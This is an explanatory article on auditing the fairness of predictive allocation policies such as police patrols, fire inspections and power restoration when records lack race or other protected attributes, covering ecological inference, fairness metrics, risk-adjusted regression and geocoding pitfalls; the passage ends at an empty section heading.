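# Auditing fairness of predictive allocation policies when the data hold no protected-group attributes

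## What the auditor has, what is missing and why it matters

An allocation policy is a rule that decides who, or which place, gets a limited resource or burden, such as a repair, a delivery, a police patrol or an inspection. A routing policy also decides in what order and by what path. A fairness audit measures whether such a policy treats groups differently, for instance whether residents of one race wait longer for a repair than residents of another. Cities, utilities and companies now base many of these policies on predictions from past records. The records usually show where and when something happened and what came of it, but they rarely show the race, sex or national origin of the people affected. Lawyers call these protected attributes because the law forbids discrimination based on them. An auditor therefore has to compare groups without knowing who belongs to them.

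### Three policies and their records

Police patrols are the best-known case. In the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the proceedings of a workshop, the law professor Andrew Ferguson describes an early tool that borrowed from seismology and relied on research showing that certain property crimes tend to be followed by similar offences soon afterwards and nearby. The software used the type, time and place of past incidents and calls for service to mark boxes of 500 by 500 feet where a particular crime looked more likely. Officers then patrolled those boxes or parked a car in them. Many of the first programmes have since ended or changed, but Ferguson says prediction is now common in everyday policing systems.

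Building inspections are also scarce. San Jose, California, has more than 4,500 properties with three or more units, and *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) notes that the city cannot inspect every unit every year. New York's Fire Department has about 330,000 buildings to choose from. It schedules visits with a model called ALARM, which scores each building's risk from one (highest) to nine (lowest). The New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists the model's inputs as dispatch records, building characteristics, calls to the city's 311 complaint line, felony crimes, census data and civilian injuries. The department reports that it collects no identifying information for ALARM or for a routing tool that ranks small districts by travel time to determine where the dispatch system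 looks first for an ambulance.

After a storm, a utility has to decide which neighbourhoods to reconnect first. *Multi-agent Modeling of Hazard-Household-Infrastructure Nexus for Equitable Resilience Assessment* (2021) compares several orders of repair in a simulated community resembling Harris County, Texas. Starting with the most populous areas cut the probability of hardship by 2% for the vulnerable group and 4% for the other. Starting with the areas of highest social vulnerability raised the risk for White residents but was more equitable. Unlike the simulation, a real utility's log does not record which group each household belongs to.

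Invented entries for the three cases might look like this:

| Time | Place | Action | Outcome | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March, 22:10 | Box 118 | Patrol, 20 minutes | One stop, no arrest | Not recorded |
| 15 March, 09:30 | 41 Mill Street | Fire inspection | Two violations | Not recorded |
| 16 March, 13:45 | Hill Road, feeder 7 | Repair crew, third in order | Power back after 19 hours | Not recorded |

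The place column makes an audit possible. A census gives the area composition, meaning the share of an area's population that belongs to each group, and the auditor can attach those shares to every record from the area. *Energy Inequality in Climate Hazards* (2022) does this for power cuts, comparing their length with median income and with the percentages of Black and Hispanic residents in census tracts and ZIP codes. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) does the same for building complaints in New York, using the income and racial composition of the tract.

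Location serves here as a proxy, an observed variable that stands in for an unobserved protected attribute. Surnames can also serve as proxies. Wang, Yin and colleagues warn in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of methods for incomplete data, that an audit may overstate or understate the difference between groups when the proxy predicts the attribute poorly.

### Why the labels are missing

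Protected attributes are often missing because nobody collected them. A repair ticket is used to send a crew to an address, and the crew doesn't need to know the residents' race. Sometimes the law forbids collecting this data. US lenders, for example, are not allowed to collect race for credit cards or car loans, as Kallus, Mao and Zhou point out in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019). People also decline to answer. Health plans lack race data on most of their members partly because patients fear that their answers will be used against them.

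A model that doesn't use race can still treat racial groups differently, though an agency may argue otherwise. Wang and colleagues use the term "fairness under unawareness" for the standard that a model make no explicit use of protected attributes. This standard is easy to meet but guarantees little about the model's effects. For example, a model trained on past complaints will send few crews to a district with few complaints. If most residents of that district belong to one group, that group gets fewer crews, even though the model used only complaint counts.

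Location carries more of this kind of information than most variables do. *Spatial Fairness* (Saxena, Horn and colleagues, 2024) traces much of the link between location and race in the United States to redlining, the practice of denying mortgages and insurance to whole neighbourhoods because of their residents' race. Congress outlawed redlining in housing in 1968, but ZIP codes in many parts of the country still correlate with race, and they can also correlate with national origin and income. Dropping location from the model as well would remove some of this information, but the agency would also lose information it has good reason to use. A fire department, for example, needs to know where the old buildings are.

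An auditor also needs to measure the direction of the difference rather than presume it. In an earlier simulation of drug policing in Oakland, officers went disproportionately to minority and low-income neighbourhoods. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore and got a more mixed result. When they trained two common forecasting methods on all crime records from 2018 and 2019, the methods drifted towards giving White neighbourhoods the larger average share of officers. Their measure compares neighbourhoods, however, and does not record which individuals the officers dealt with.

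### Disparity, cause and unlawful discrimination

A disparity is the difference between two groups' average treatment or outcome. For a service that either reaches a person or does not, and for two groups A and B, it is

disparity = P(reached | group A) − P(reached | group B),

the share of group A that the service reaches minus the share of group B. An auditor may want to restrict the comparison to people who needed the service, which is a separate choice. Either way the result is a number about averages, and it implies nothing by itself about why the averages differ.

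Data scientists working for the city of Chicago and their collaborators trained a model to predict which restaurants would have a critical violation, so that food inspectors could go there first. *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (2021) traces part of the uneven timing of inspections across regions to differences between inspectors. Some cited critical violations in fewer than 3% of their visits and others in more than 40%. The model learned to favour restaurants that strict inspectors had visited, so regions with strict inspectors got their inspections early and other regions waited. An audit by area composition could detect a real gap between groups here, but an official who responded by looking for bias against the residents would miss the effect of inspector strictness.

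The attorney general of Washington, D.C., sued Amazon in December 2024 for leaving two ZIP codes east of the Anacostia River out of its fastest delivery service. About 48,000 subscribers there kept paying full price, according to the D.C. Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Amazon*. Both ZIP codes are majority Black, according to the headline of Axios' *D.C. sues Amazon for excluding majority Black ZIP codes from Prime delivery* (2024). Amazon denies discriminating and says it acted to protect its drivers, as reported in NBC Boston's *Amazon sued for secretly excluding two Washington neighborhoods from expedited delivery*. The suit rests on consumer protection law and alleges that Amazon concealed the exclusion from paying subscribers, a claim that a court can decide without anyone measuring a racial disparity.

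Whether a disparity is unlawful depends on the legal rule in force. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, where a neutral-looking policy harms one protected group more than another. A statistical audit bears most directly on disparate impact, and the reach of that theory has recently shrunk. The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers programmes that receive federal money, arguing that the statute prohibits only intentional discrimination. Once the change took effect on 10 December 2025, disparate impact could no longer support a complaint under those regulations. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) followed in June 2026.

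### A town with three areas

Suppose a town has three areas of 1,000 residents each. Every resident belongs to group A or group B, and a city service reaches some of them. The census gives the group composition of each area, and the service's log gives the number of people reached.

| | Group A | Group B | Reached | Not reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | 800 | 200 | 700 | 300 |
| Area 2 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
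| Area 3 | 200 | 800 | 300 | 700 |

The auditor wants to know how many members of each group the service reached. For Area 1 that means filling in the four inner cells of this table:

| Area 1 | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached | ? | ? | 700 |
| Not reached | ? | ? | 300 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The auditor knows the table's row and column totals, which statisticians call the margins, but not its cells. Knowing any one cell would be enough to work out the other three. Let *b* be the number of group B residents whom the service reached. Then it reached 700 − *b* members of group A, and it missed 200 − *b* members of group B and 100 + *b* members of group A. Every row and column adds up for any *b* from 0 to 200, so the service's log and the census would look the same whether it reached nobody in group B or everyone.

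Kallus and colleagues put this in terms of identification. A quantity is identified if the data and the stated assumptions fix it to a single value. If several values fit equally well, it is unidentified, and more data of the same kind will not show which is correct. Sampling error, by contrast, shrinks as records accumulate. Ten more years of logs without a group column would therefore give the auditor more precise margins but leave the cells as undetermined as before.

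More areas do not close the gap either. In Area 1 the overall rate is a weighted mix of the two group rates:

0.7 = 0.8 × (rate for A) + 0.2 × (rate for B).

That is one equation with two unknowns. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) calls its general form the accounting identity. It holds exactly in every area, but each new area adds one equation and two unknowns. To get a single answer, the auditor has to add an assumption, for example that each group's rate is the same everywhere. How far the answer can be trusted then depends on that assumption.

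### Place-based and person-based policies

For one large class of policies, those that reach everyone in an area, the auditor can work out every cell. Suppose the service in Area 1 were a truck that sprays every street against mosquitoes. It would reach all 1,000 residents, so the "not reached" margin would be zero. Both cells in that row would then also be zero, and the service would have reached exactly 800 members of group A and 200 of group B. The auditor needs no assumption about behaviour, only a correct count of how many members of each group live there.

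A place-based policy treats everyone in the same area the same way, as the truck does. A person-based policy can treat two people in the same area differently. Kallus and colleagues prove the general result for two groups and a yes-or-no outcome. If, in practically every area, everyone has the same outcome or everyone belongs to the same group, the disparity can be calculated exactly from the data. If some areas contain both outcomes and both groups, at least two different disparities fit the same data. The service in the invented town is person-based, since it reaches some people and misses others in every area, and all three areas have members of both groups.

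In policing, the two terms have narrower meanings. Speakers at the National Academies workshop used "place-based" for forecasts of where crime will occur and "person-based" for forecasts of who will commit it or suffer it. An auditor mainly needs to know whether treatment varies within the areas that the census figures cover. ALARM scores buildings, which are places, but one census tract contains many buildings with different scores. Two neighbours in that tract can get different treatment, so the policy is person-based at the tract level. A 500-foot patrol box raises the same difficulty if the composition figures describe a larger area around it.

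One programme can also be of both kinds, depending on what the auditor counts. Everyone in a box receives the same patrol hours, but officers choose which people to stop and search once they are there. In the National Academies' workshop proceedings, several speakers, including the criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe, insisted that predictive policing includes the police response to a forecast. An audit of patrol hours may have a firm answer even when an audit of stops, using the same boxes and the same census, does not.

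### The ecological fallacy

In the town's figures, the service's reach falls from 70% to 50% to 30% as group B's share rises from 20% to 50% to 80%. A pattern among areas may not hold among individuals, so we cannot conclude from these figures alone that the service passes over members of group B. Social scientists call this mistaken inference an ecological fallacy and have known of the danger since at least 1950.

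Kuriwaki and McCartan illustrate the problem with the US presidential election of 1968. George Wallace, a third-party candidate with the most segregationist platform in the race, won over a third of the vote in the former Confederate states. Election returns give his total in each county, and the census gives the Black share of the county's voting-age population, but neither source breaks down the vote by race. Wallace did worse in counties with a larger Black share in South Carolina, but better in such counties in neighboring North Carolina. Someone who fitted a line to the North Carolina counties and extended it to a hypothetical all-Black county would conclude that Black voters preferred Wallace more than other voters did.

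Black voters did not support Wallace. In an academic survey of the election, only 0.3% of Black respondents who reported voting in the former Confederate states said they had voted for him. The slope in North Carolina came from White voters, who supported Wallace more strongly in places where more Black people lived. Observers at the time explained this as a reaction to the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965. The county figures give Wallace's votes as a share of all voting-age adults, so they also reflect turnout, which was lower among Black Southerners. This affects the size of the slopes, but Kuriwaki and McCartan do not think it gives reason to doubt the conclusion about Black voters.

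The South Carolina line happened to slope in the right direction. An analyst with only the county returns would have had no more reason to trust it than the North Carolina line. It took a survey of individuals to show which line was right.

A within-area gap and a contextual effect can each produce a slope like these. A within-area gap is a difference in outcome between members of different groups who live in the same area. A contextual effect is a difference in outcome between members of the same group who live in areas of different composition. In North Carolina, the contextual effect among White voters was strong enough to hide a very large gap between Black and White voters in the same counties.

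The town's three pairs of totals allow the same range of explanations. The service may neglect group B in every area. It may treat neighbours alike whatever their group, but work badly in Area 3, where most of group B lives. Members of group B may even fare better than their group A neighbours in all three areas. Each of these cases would call for a different remedy.

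## Choosing the comparison before looking at the results

Residents of the invented town either received the service or didn't, so there was only one outcome to compare, but most policies have several. An auditor of police patrols could compare patrol hours, stops or searches that found nothing, and could count them per resident or per person on the street. The same allocation can look fair on one comparison and unfair on another, so an auditor who chooses after seeing the results can often find one that supports a conclusion they had already reached.

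### Benefit or burden

The auditor first needs to decide whether people are better off with more or less of the resource, because that determines which group a disparity harms. Restored power is a benefit and a police frisk is a burden, but other cases are mixed. A fire inspection helps a tenant with faulty wiring but may cost the landlord money, and a district's tenants and landlords may belong to different groups. Patrols can bring both faster help and more stops, so patrol hours and stops need separate audits.

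Some statistical tests need this decision as an input. The test in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) requires the auditor to name the adverse direction in advance and checks for a disparity only in that direction. Detecting a gap in the other direction requires a second test.

### The population at risk

The denominator of a rate here is the population at risk, meaning everyone the policy could have reached. For home inspections that is the residents, but for street stops it is whoever is on the street, and a shopping district with few residents may have thousands of visitors at noon. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) applies mobility data, which track where people spend their time, to policing in New York and concludes that using such data can substantially change estimates of racial bias.

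An auditor who counts only a delivery service's customers leaves out people who never signed up because the service was poor where they live. Counting only applicants for a repair grant has the same weakness.

The denominator of a rate can also depend on an earlier decision. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, examined 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011 to see whom officers frisked for weapons. They estimated that 2.7% of the White pedestrians stopped carried a weapon, against 1.5% of the Black and 1.7% of the Hispanic pedestrians. This is weak evidence that officers stopped minorities with less reason for suspicion. If they did, comparing frisk rates among people already stopped would leave out part of the burden on minorities, even if the rates were equal.

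### What to measure

An audit can compare groups on selection, the amount received, the waiting time or the rate of mistakes. In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues simulated a programme of free rides to court for clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California. The programme gave rides to the clients whose attendance would rise most per dollar. With a budget of $80,000, it spent an average of $7.40 per White client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client, because Vietnamese clients tended to live farther from the courthouse and their rides cost more. For the same reason, equal spending would not have given the two groups equal numbers of rides.

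An auditor who measures outcomes also has to choose a reference point. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues, 2022) shows that, except under stringent conditions, a policy can't give groups both equal improvement over a baseline and equal loss relative to the best possible outcome. Suppose group A used to wait 40 hours for power after a storm and group B 20 hours, and the best possible wait for each is 10 hours. A new repair order saves both groups 10 hours. The improvement is equal, but group A still waits 20 hours longer than the best possible time, while group B now waits no longer than that.

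### Five tests and three inspection plans

Suppose inspectors look for fire hazards in 200 rented homes, half of them occupied by group A and half by group B. For the moment, suppose also that the auditor knows everything, including the hazards in homes that nobody visited. There are five common tests of equality:

- Equal rates: P(visited | A) = P(visited | B)
- Equal rates among those in need: P(visited | hazard, A) = P(visited | hazard, B)
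- Equal false-positive rates: P(visited | no hazard, A) = P(visited | no hazard, B)
- Equal false-negative rates: P(not visited | hazard, A) = P(not visited | hazard, B)
- Equal yield per action: P(hazard | visited, A) = P(hazard | visited, B)

Equal rates among those in need and equal false-negative rates are the same requirement, because every hazardous home is either visited or missed. In this example, 50 of group A's homes and 20 of group B's have a hazard. The table compares three ways of visiting group B while visits to group A stay the same.

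| | Group A | Group B, plan 1 | Group B, plan 2 | Group B, plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes visited | 40 of 100 | 28 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Hazardous homes visited | 30 of 50 | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Overall rate | 40% | 28% | 40% | 20% |
| Rate among those in need | 60% | 60% | 80% | 75% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| False-negative rate | 40% | 40% | 20% | 25% |
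| Yield per visit | 75% | 43% | 40% | 75% |

Under plan 1, the visit rate for hazardous homes is the same in both groups, as is the rate for safe homes, but group B has a lower overall visit rate and fewer hazards found per visit. Plan 2 equalises only the overall visit rate, and plan 3 equalises only the number of hazards found per visit.

Careful planning can't usually remove the conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group's homes with a hazard, *t* the share of hazardous homes visited and *f* the share of safe homes visited. Then

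overall rate = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*, and yield = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If *p* differs between the groups but *t* and *f* are the same, the overall rates match only when *t* = *f*, meaning inspectors find hazards no better than chance. The yields match only when *f* = 0, meaning inspectors never visit a safe home.

In *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018) favour equal rates among those in need. They call an allocation α-fair if |*f*ᵢ − *f*ⱼ| ≤ α for every pair of groups, where *f*ᵢ is the expected share of people in need in group *i* who receive the resource. The split this requires depends on how well the agency can find the people in need. For example, an agency might have 60 repair visits for two districts of 1,000 homes each, with 100 damaged homes in the first and 50 in the second. If crews pick homes at random, 30 visits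 per district give every damaged home a 3% chance of a visit. If crews can identify the damaged homes, the same split reaches 30% of them in the first district and 60% in the second, and it takes 40 visits in the first and 20 in the second to equalise the rates at 40%.

Error rates have a serious weakness as tests of a decision rule, because they can differ between groups even when the rule ignores group membership. Grossman, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, imagine two groups of 100 defendants awaiting trial. Each defendant has either a 10% or a 40% chance of violating the terms of release, and the 40% class includes 30 members of Group 1 and 40 of Group 2. A judge who can tell the classes apart detains everyone at 40% and releases everyone else. Among the defendants who would have kept to the terms, the judge detains 22% of Group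 1 and 31% of Group 2. Statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality, meaning that a group average depends on how risk is spread within the group as well as on the decision-maker's threshold. Some legal scholars still regard unequal error rates as grounds for further investigation. Grossman and colleagues reply that a difference in selection rates can prompt the same investigation and is easier to understand.

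Yield tests share this weakness. Jung and colleagues give the example of a bank that lends to anyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying. If the White applicants who qualify all have a 95% chance and the Black applicants who qualify all have a 99% chance, Black borrowers will repay more often, and the bank will appear to have held them to a higher standard. Yield tests of the same programme can also reach different conclusions. Coviello and Persico concluded from New York's stop-and-frisk data that officers were not biased against African Americans, because stops of White pedestrians were less productive. Jung and colleagues' weapon estimates suggest the opposite, perhaps partly because the two teams defined a productive stop differently.

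In practice, the auditor doesn't know everything in the table. With a log of visits and a census, the auditor can attempt the test of equal rates. The yield test also needs the findings of each visit, which inspection logs usually contain. Both tests still require an estimate of who belongs to which group. The other tests depend on hazards in homes that nobody visited, so they require a measure of need that doesn't come from the inspections, such as a survey or a random sample of homes. Complaints and arrests are often the only substitute available, and they reflect reporting and enforcement as well as need.

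### When the target is wrong

A well-known case from health care shows how much depends on the measure of need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial score that selected patients for a programme of extra help with complex conditions. At one health system, according to lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and those above the 55th got a referral.

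The score predicted future health-care costs. Because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on White patients who were equally ill. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

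An audit of how accurately the score predicted cost could have missed the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would have passed a conventional validity check, since cost reliably measures the use of care. For the same reason, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, want auditors to establish who chose the objective and which alternatives they considered. A city could make the same mistake if it aims to fix damage but sends repair crews where it predicts complaints.

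### Which differences to adjust for

An auditor who doesn't account for real need can find a disparity between groups even when homes with the same need are treated equally. In plan 1, inspectors visit 40% of group A's homes and 28% of group B's, but the gap disappears once the auditor compares hazardous homes with hazardous homes and safe homes with safe homes. Statisticians call the error in the raw comparison omitted-variable bias.

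The opposite mistake, included-variable bias, hides a disparity. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma for promotion, because the diploma had little to do with performance and excluded many Black employees. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, model such a rule, under which nobody without a diploma gets promoted and everyone else's chance rises with experience. If 70% of White and 30% of Black employees have a diploma, their model gives promotion rates of 35% and 15%. Comparing only employees with the same experience and diploma status would reduce the gap to zero, because the diploma requirement creates it.

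Adjusting for location can also hide discrimination. Jung and colleagues point out that a study of redlining that adjusted for the borrower's neighbourhood would find no racial discrimination, because the neighbourhood was the means of discriminating. Similarly, if a police department sends patrols in exact proportion to last year's recorded incidents, adjusting for those incidents removes any disparity by construction, even if the records partly reflect where officers were already patrolling.

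### Risk-adjusted regression

Jung and colleagues propose a way to avoid both mistakes. They use every available variable to estimate need, or in their case risk, and then adjust for that estimate alone. A variable such as neighbourhood then counts only to the extent that it predicts the outcome the policy is meant to address. They tested the method on the New York stops in three steps.

First, they trained a model on people whom officers had frisked in 2008 and 2009, where the forms show whether the officer found a weapon. They used it to estimate μ, the chance of finding a weapon on a person if an officer frisked them, for everyone stopped in 2010 and 2011. Next, they fitted

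log-odds of a frisk = θ(group) + *g*(μ),

where *g* is a flexible function of risk and θ is zero for White pedestrians. A positive θ for another group means that officers frisked its members more often than White pedestrians who were equally likely to carry a weapon. Raising *e* to the power θ gives the ratio of the odds.

| Adjustment | Black pedestrians' odds of a frisk relative to White | Hispanic pedestrians' odds relative to White |
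|---|---|---|
| None | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| All recorded variables | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | about 2.0 | about 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | about 2.0 | about 1.6 |

Adjusting for everything made the disparity look smallest. The forms included items such as "furtive movements", which correlated with race but were weak predictors of whether someone had a weapon. The risk-adjusted ratios were larger than the raw ones because the White pedestrians in these stops were, on average, more likely to be armed.

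The last step checks how much an unrecorded factor, such as something an officer noticed but the form has no box for, could change the answer. Jung and colleagues assumed that such a factor could as much as triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, and that it could be common in one group and rare in another. Even under these assumptions, officers frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than White pedestrians of equal risk. Jung and colleagues had tested whether tripling was a severe enough assumption by deleting 20 recorded circumstances from simulated data with a known disparity, and the resulting range still contained the true value.

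The method assumes that finding weapons is the only legitimate purpose of a frisk. A police department might argue that frisks in high-crime areas also deter crime, so Jung and colleagues added location, although this can reintroduce included-variable bias. Any fault in the target also carries over to the audit. If an auditor of the health-care programme had measured need by predicted cost, the audit would have found nothing wrong at the automatic qualification stage, because patients with equal scores qualified on equal terms.

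New York's forms also recorded the race of each person stopped. An auditor with only locations can still build a risk model without race, but the second step requires group membership. The auditor could instead compare areas with similar estimated risk but different racial composition, though this brings back the danger of the ecological fallacy.

An auditor can also use estimated risk to compare a policy with a feasible alternative. Grossman and colleagues did this for about 1.5 million police stops in California in 2022, in which officers made discretionary searches of 20% of Black, 15% of Hispanic and 9% of White people. They found that searching only people above a set level of estimated risk could recover more contraband with fewer searches and smaller disparities. Banks et al. (2026) note in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* that an executive order now directs US agencies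 away from disparate-impact liability. Even where such a finding has no legal force, a police department can still use it to adopt a better search rule.

### Fixing the plan in advance

After settling the main comparison, the auditor still has many smaller choices to make, such as which months to include, where to draw the areas and how large a gap matters. Teusch and Keszöcze (2026) give an example of how these choices can go wrong in *Freeze, Validate, Report*, a study of where to put urban transport stations. Plan 1 leaves one neighbourhood 0 metres from a station and another 1,000 metres away, an average of 500. Plan 2 leaves them 400 and 500 metres away, a better average of 450. An analyst who scores each plan only on its best-served neighbourhood will report 0 and 400 metres and choose plan 1.

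One remedy is to fix the trips, groups, map grid and selection rule before comparing any plans. Analysts tried this on taxi trips in Porto and ride-hail trips in Chicago. The data held no attributes of the travellers, so they sorted trips into four groups by a socioeconomic score for the area where each trip began. Seven methods each used one set of trips to choose 200 station sites from 300 candidates. The analysts then scored all seven plans on a second set of trips, adding the distance from each trip's start to the nearest station and from its end to the nearest station. For each group, they calculated the 90th percentile, the total distance that 90% of trips stay within. The selection rule was to pick the plan with the lowest 90th percentile for its worst-off group. The program loaded a third set of trips only after recording the winner, and scored only that plan on them.

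In Porto, the rule selected a method that adapts service to local distances, with a worst-group figure of 885 metres on the second set and 872 on the third. In Chicago, the same method had the best overall 90th percentile, 1,272 metres, but its worst-group figure was more than 11 kilometres. The rule instead selected a simple plan that puts stations near the busiest grid cells, with a worst-group figure of 1,735 metres on the second set and 1,656 on the third. If the rule had prioritised the gap between group averages, it would have selected a different plan in each city.

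The winners were also fragile. Chicago's led the runner-up by only 22 metres, and resampling the trips could reverse the order. When Teusch and Keszöcze later doubled the number of candidate sites to 600, the winner changed in both cities. Fixing the plan in advance made each change traceable to a particular input, but it didn't produce a uniquely right answer. An authority could still try out inputs privately and then "fix" the ones it likes. Teusch and Keszöcze acknowledge that their own records have no outside timestamp, and they recommend publishing the rules before any proposals arrive. For an audit by location, those rules should include the size of the areas, since redrawing them can change the result.

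The rules should also include a tolerance, the largest disparity the auditor will accept. A common choice is the four-fifths rule, which flags a policy if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* criticises it as a crude test that is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination. Plan 1 would fail the four-fifths rule, with selection rates of 28% and 40%, although inspectors treated homes with the same need alike.

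Tang and colleagues distinguish between using a tolerance to certify a violation and using it for early screening. Certifying a violation requires strong evidence that the disparity exceeds the tolerance. If the tolerance is 5 percentage points and the estimated disparity is 8 with a lower confidence bound of 3, the data support a disparity but do not certify a violation. For early screening, where missing a problem may do more harm than a false alarm, they offer more sensitive tests that would raise more false alarms near the tolerance. Both kinds of test assume that the auditor knows who belongs to the group, so their margins of error cover chance variation in the sample but not error in estimating membership from addresses.

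## Measuring who lives where the resource goes

After settling the comparison, the auditor can join the records to a census by finding the area each record falls in, looking up how many members of each group live there, and weighting the area's treatment by those numbers. The result is the true disparity for a place-based policy, provided that the log and the census are accurate, but only an estimate for a person-based policy, where it depends on an assumption about neighbours.

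### An exact answer for place-based policies

Suppose the service in the invented town is a patrol that either covers a whole area on a given day or stays away. It visits Area 1 on 70% of days, Area 2 on 50% and Area 3 on 30%. Everyone in an area gets the same visits, so the auditor can multiply the area's visit rate by the number of residents from each group who live there.

| | Days with a visit | Group A residents | Group A × visit rate | Group B residents | Group B × visit rate |
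|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | 70% | 800 | 560 | 200 | 140 |
| Area 2 | 50% | 500 | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| Area 3 | 30% | 200 | 60 | 800 | 240 |
| Town | | 1,500 | 870 | 1,500 | 630 |

Group A gets a visit on an average of 58% of days (870 / 1,500) and group B on 42% (630 / 1,500), a disparity of 16 percentage points.

The calculation follows from the law of total probability. Pick a member of group *g* and a day at random. The chance that the patrol visits that person's area is

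P(visit | *g*) = Σ P(area | *g*) × P(visit | area, *g*),

where the sum runs over all areas. The census supplies P(area | *g*), the share of the group that lives in each area. The other factor is normally the missing piece, because a log without a group column can't show whether neighbours from different groups fare alike. Under a place-based policy they always do, so P(visit | area, *g*) is simply P(visit | area), which the auditor can read from the log. The formula also works for amounts such as patrol hours, as long as everyone in the area gets the same amount.

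Kallus and colleagues prove the general result, their Proposition 3, with a pair of limits known as the Fréchet–Hoeffding inequality. If a policy reaches a share *p* of an area's residents, and a share *q* of the residents belong to group B, then the share who are in group B and get the service lies between

max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) and min(*p*, *q*).

For a person-based service in Area 1, *p* is 0.7 and *q* is 0.2, so the limits are 0 and 0.2, the same range of 0 to 200 people as before. The limits are equal, leaving only one possible value, when a policy reaches everyone (*p* is 1 and both limits equal *q*) or nobody (both limits are 0).

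Treating each area on each day as a separate case keeps *p* at 0 or 1, even when the visit rate is 70%, because on any one day the patrol reaches everybody in an area or nobody. The limits therefore meet, and averaging the daily answers gives 58% and 42%. Kallus and colleagues state the proposition for the decision and the true outcome together, which here would mean a visit and the need for one, but the same proof works for visits alone.

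The same three percentages were ambiguous when they represented the share of residents reached. Now there are no differences between neighbours that the area totals could mask, so the ecological fallacy can't arise.

The 16 points measure only how often the patrol comes, not whom the officers stop. They also don't show whether the areas need equal numbers of visits. If Area 1 has more burglaries per resident, a fair plan might send more patrols there.

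### Placing the records on the map

Most logs hold addresses or coordinates, which the auditor has to geocode, or match to census areas. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, and the technology site Gizmodo geocoded millions of recommendations from PredPol. This program marks 500-by-500-foot boxes for police officers to patrol. The Census Bureau's geocoding service failed to place 780 of 110,814 locations, or 0.7%, and the reporters dropped them.

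A loss that small can hardly change a citywide result, but a larger one can, especially if it falls mostly on one district, as may happen when the address file doesn't yet include new housing. The auditor should therefore report the failure rate for each district as well as the overall rate. Wrong matches are harder to notice than failures. Some geocoders place an incomplete address at the centre of its ZIP code, so a long run of records with identical coordinates suggests wrong matches.

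Even a correctly located point may not represent the whole area around it. The PredPol reports gave an address at the centre of each box, and the reporters looked up the census area for that address. A box that straddled a boundary was therefore counted entirely in one census area.

Places with no records matter too, because an auditor who starts from the log and attaches census figures to it will leave out those places and their residents. In the PredPol audit, about 10% of the census areas had no predictions. The reporters started from the full list of areas in each jurisdiction. For city police, they assumed that the department patrolled everything inside the city limits. Sheriffs' counties often include cities with their own police, so the reporters obtained the sheriffs' patrol maps.

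### Choosing the area

A PredPol box covers just under six acres, about one city block. The reporters matched each box to a block group, a census area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people, because no smaller unit had recent figures on race and income. The block groups in their data averaged 28 blocks each.

Redrawing the areas can change the measured disparity even when the patrols stay the same. If the census published a single figure for Areas 1 and 2 of the invented town, the auditor would see 1,300 members of group A and 700 of group B, with visits on an average of 60% of days. The disparity would be 12 points instead of 16. Combining Areas 1 and 3 would reduce it to zero, because the merged area and Area 2 would both have a 50% visit rate. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. An auditor can detect it by repeating the calculation with larger or smaller areas and checking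 whether the disparity changes.

The error arises because people in a merged area no longer all get the same treatment, and it also occurs whenever a policy works on a finer scale than the census figures. Suppose Area 1 has a northern and a southern half with 500 residents each, and the patrol covers the north every day and the south on 40% of days. Average coverage is still 70%. The town's true gap is 24 points if all 200 members of group B live in the south and 8 points if they all live in the north, but the census figures for Area 1 as a whole are the same in both cases.

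To see how much the use of block groups mattered for PredPol, the reporters repeated part of their analysis with single blocks, using the 2010 census. They included only the 135 block groups whose racial composition had stayed fairly stable since 2010. In 66% of these, the block with the most predictions had a higher Black or Latino share than the median block. They found the same pattern in 36 of the 46 majority-White block groups. In one of these, in Los Angeles's Northridge neighbourhood, every prediction fell on a block whose residents were almost all Latino. The main analysis understated the disparity there because it had counted those predictions towards a mostly White population.

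### Errors in the census figures

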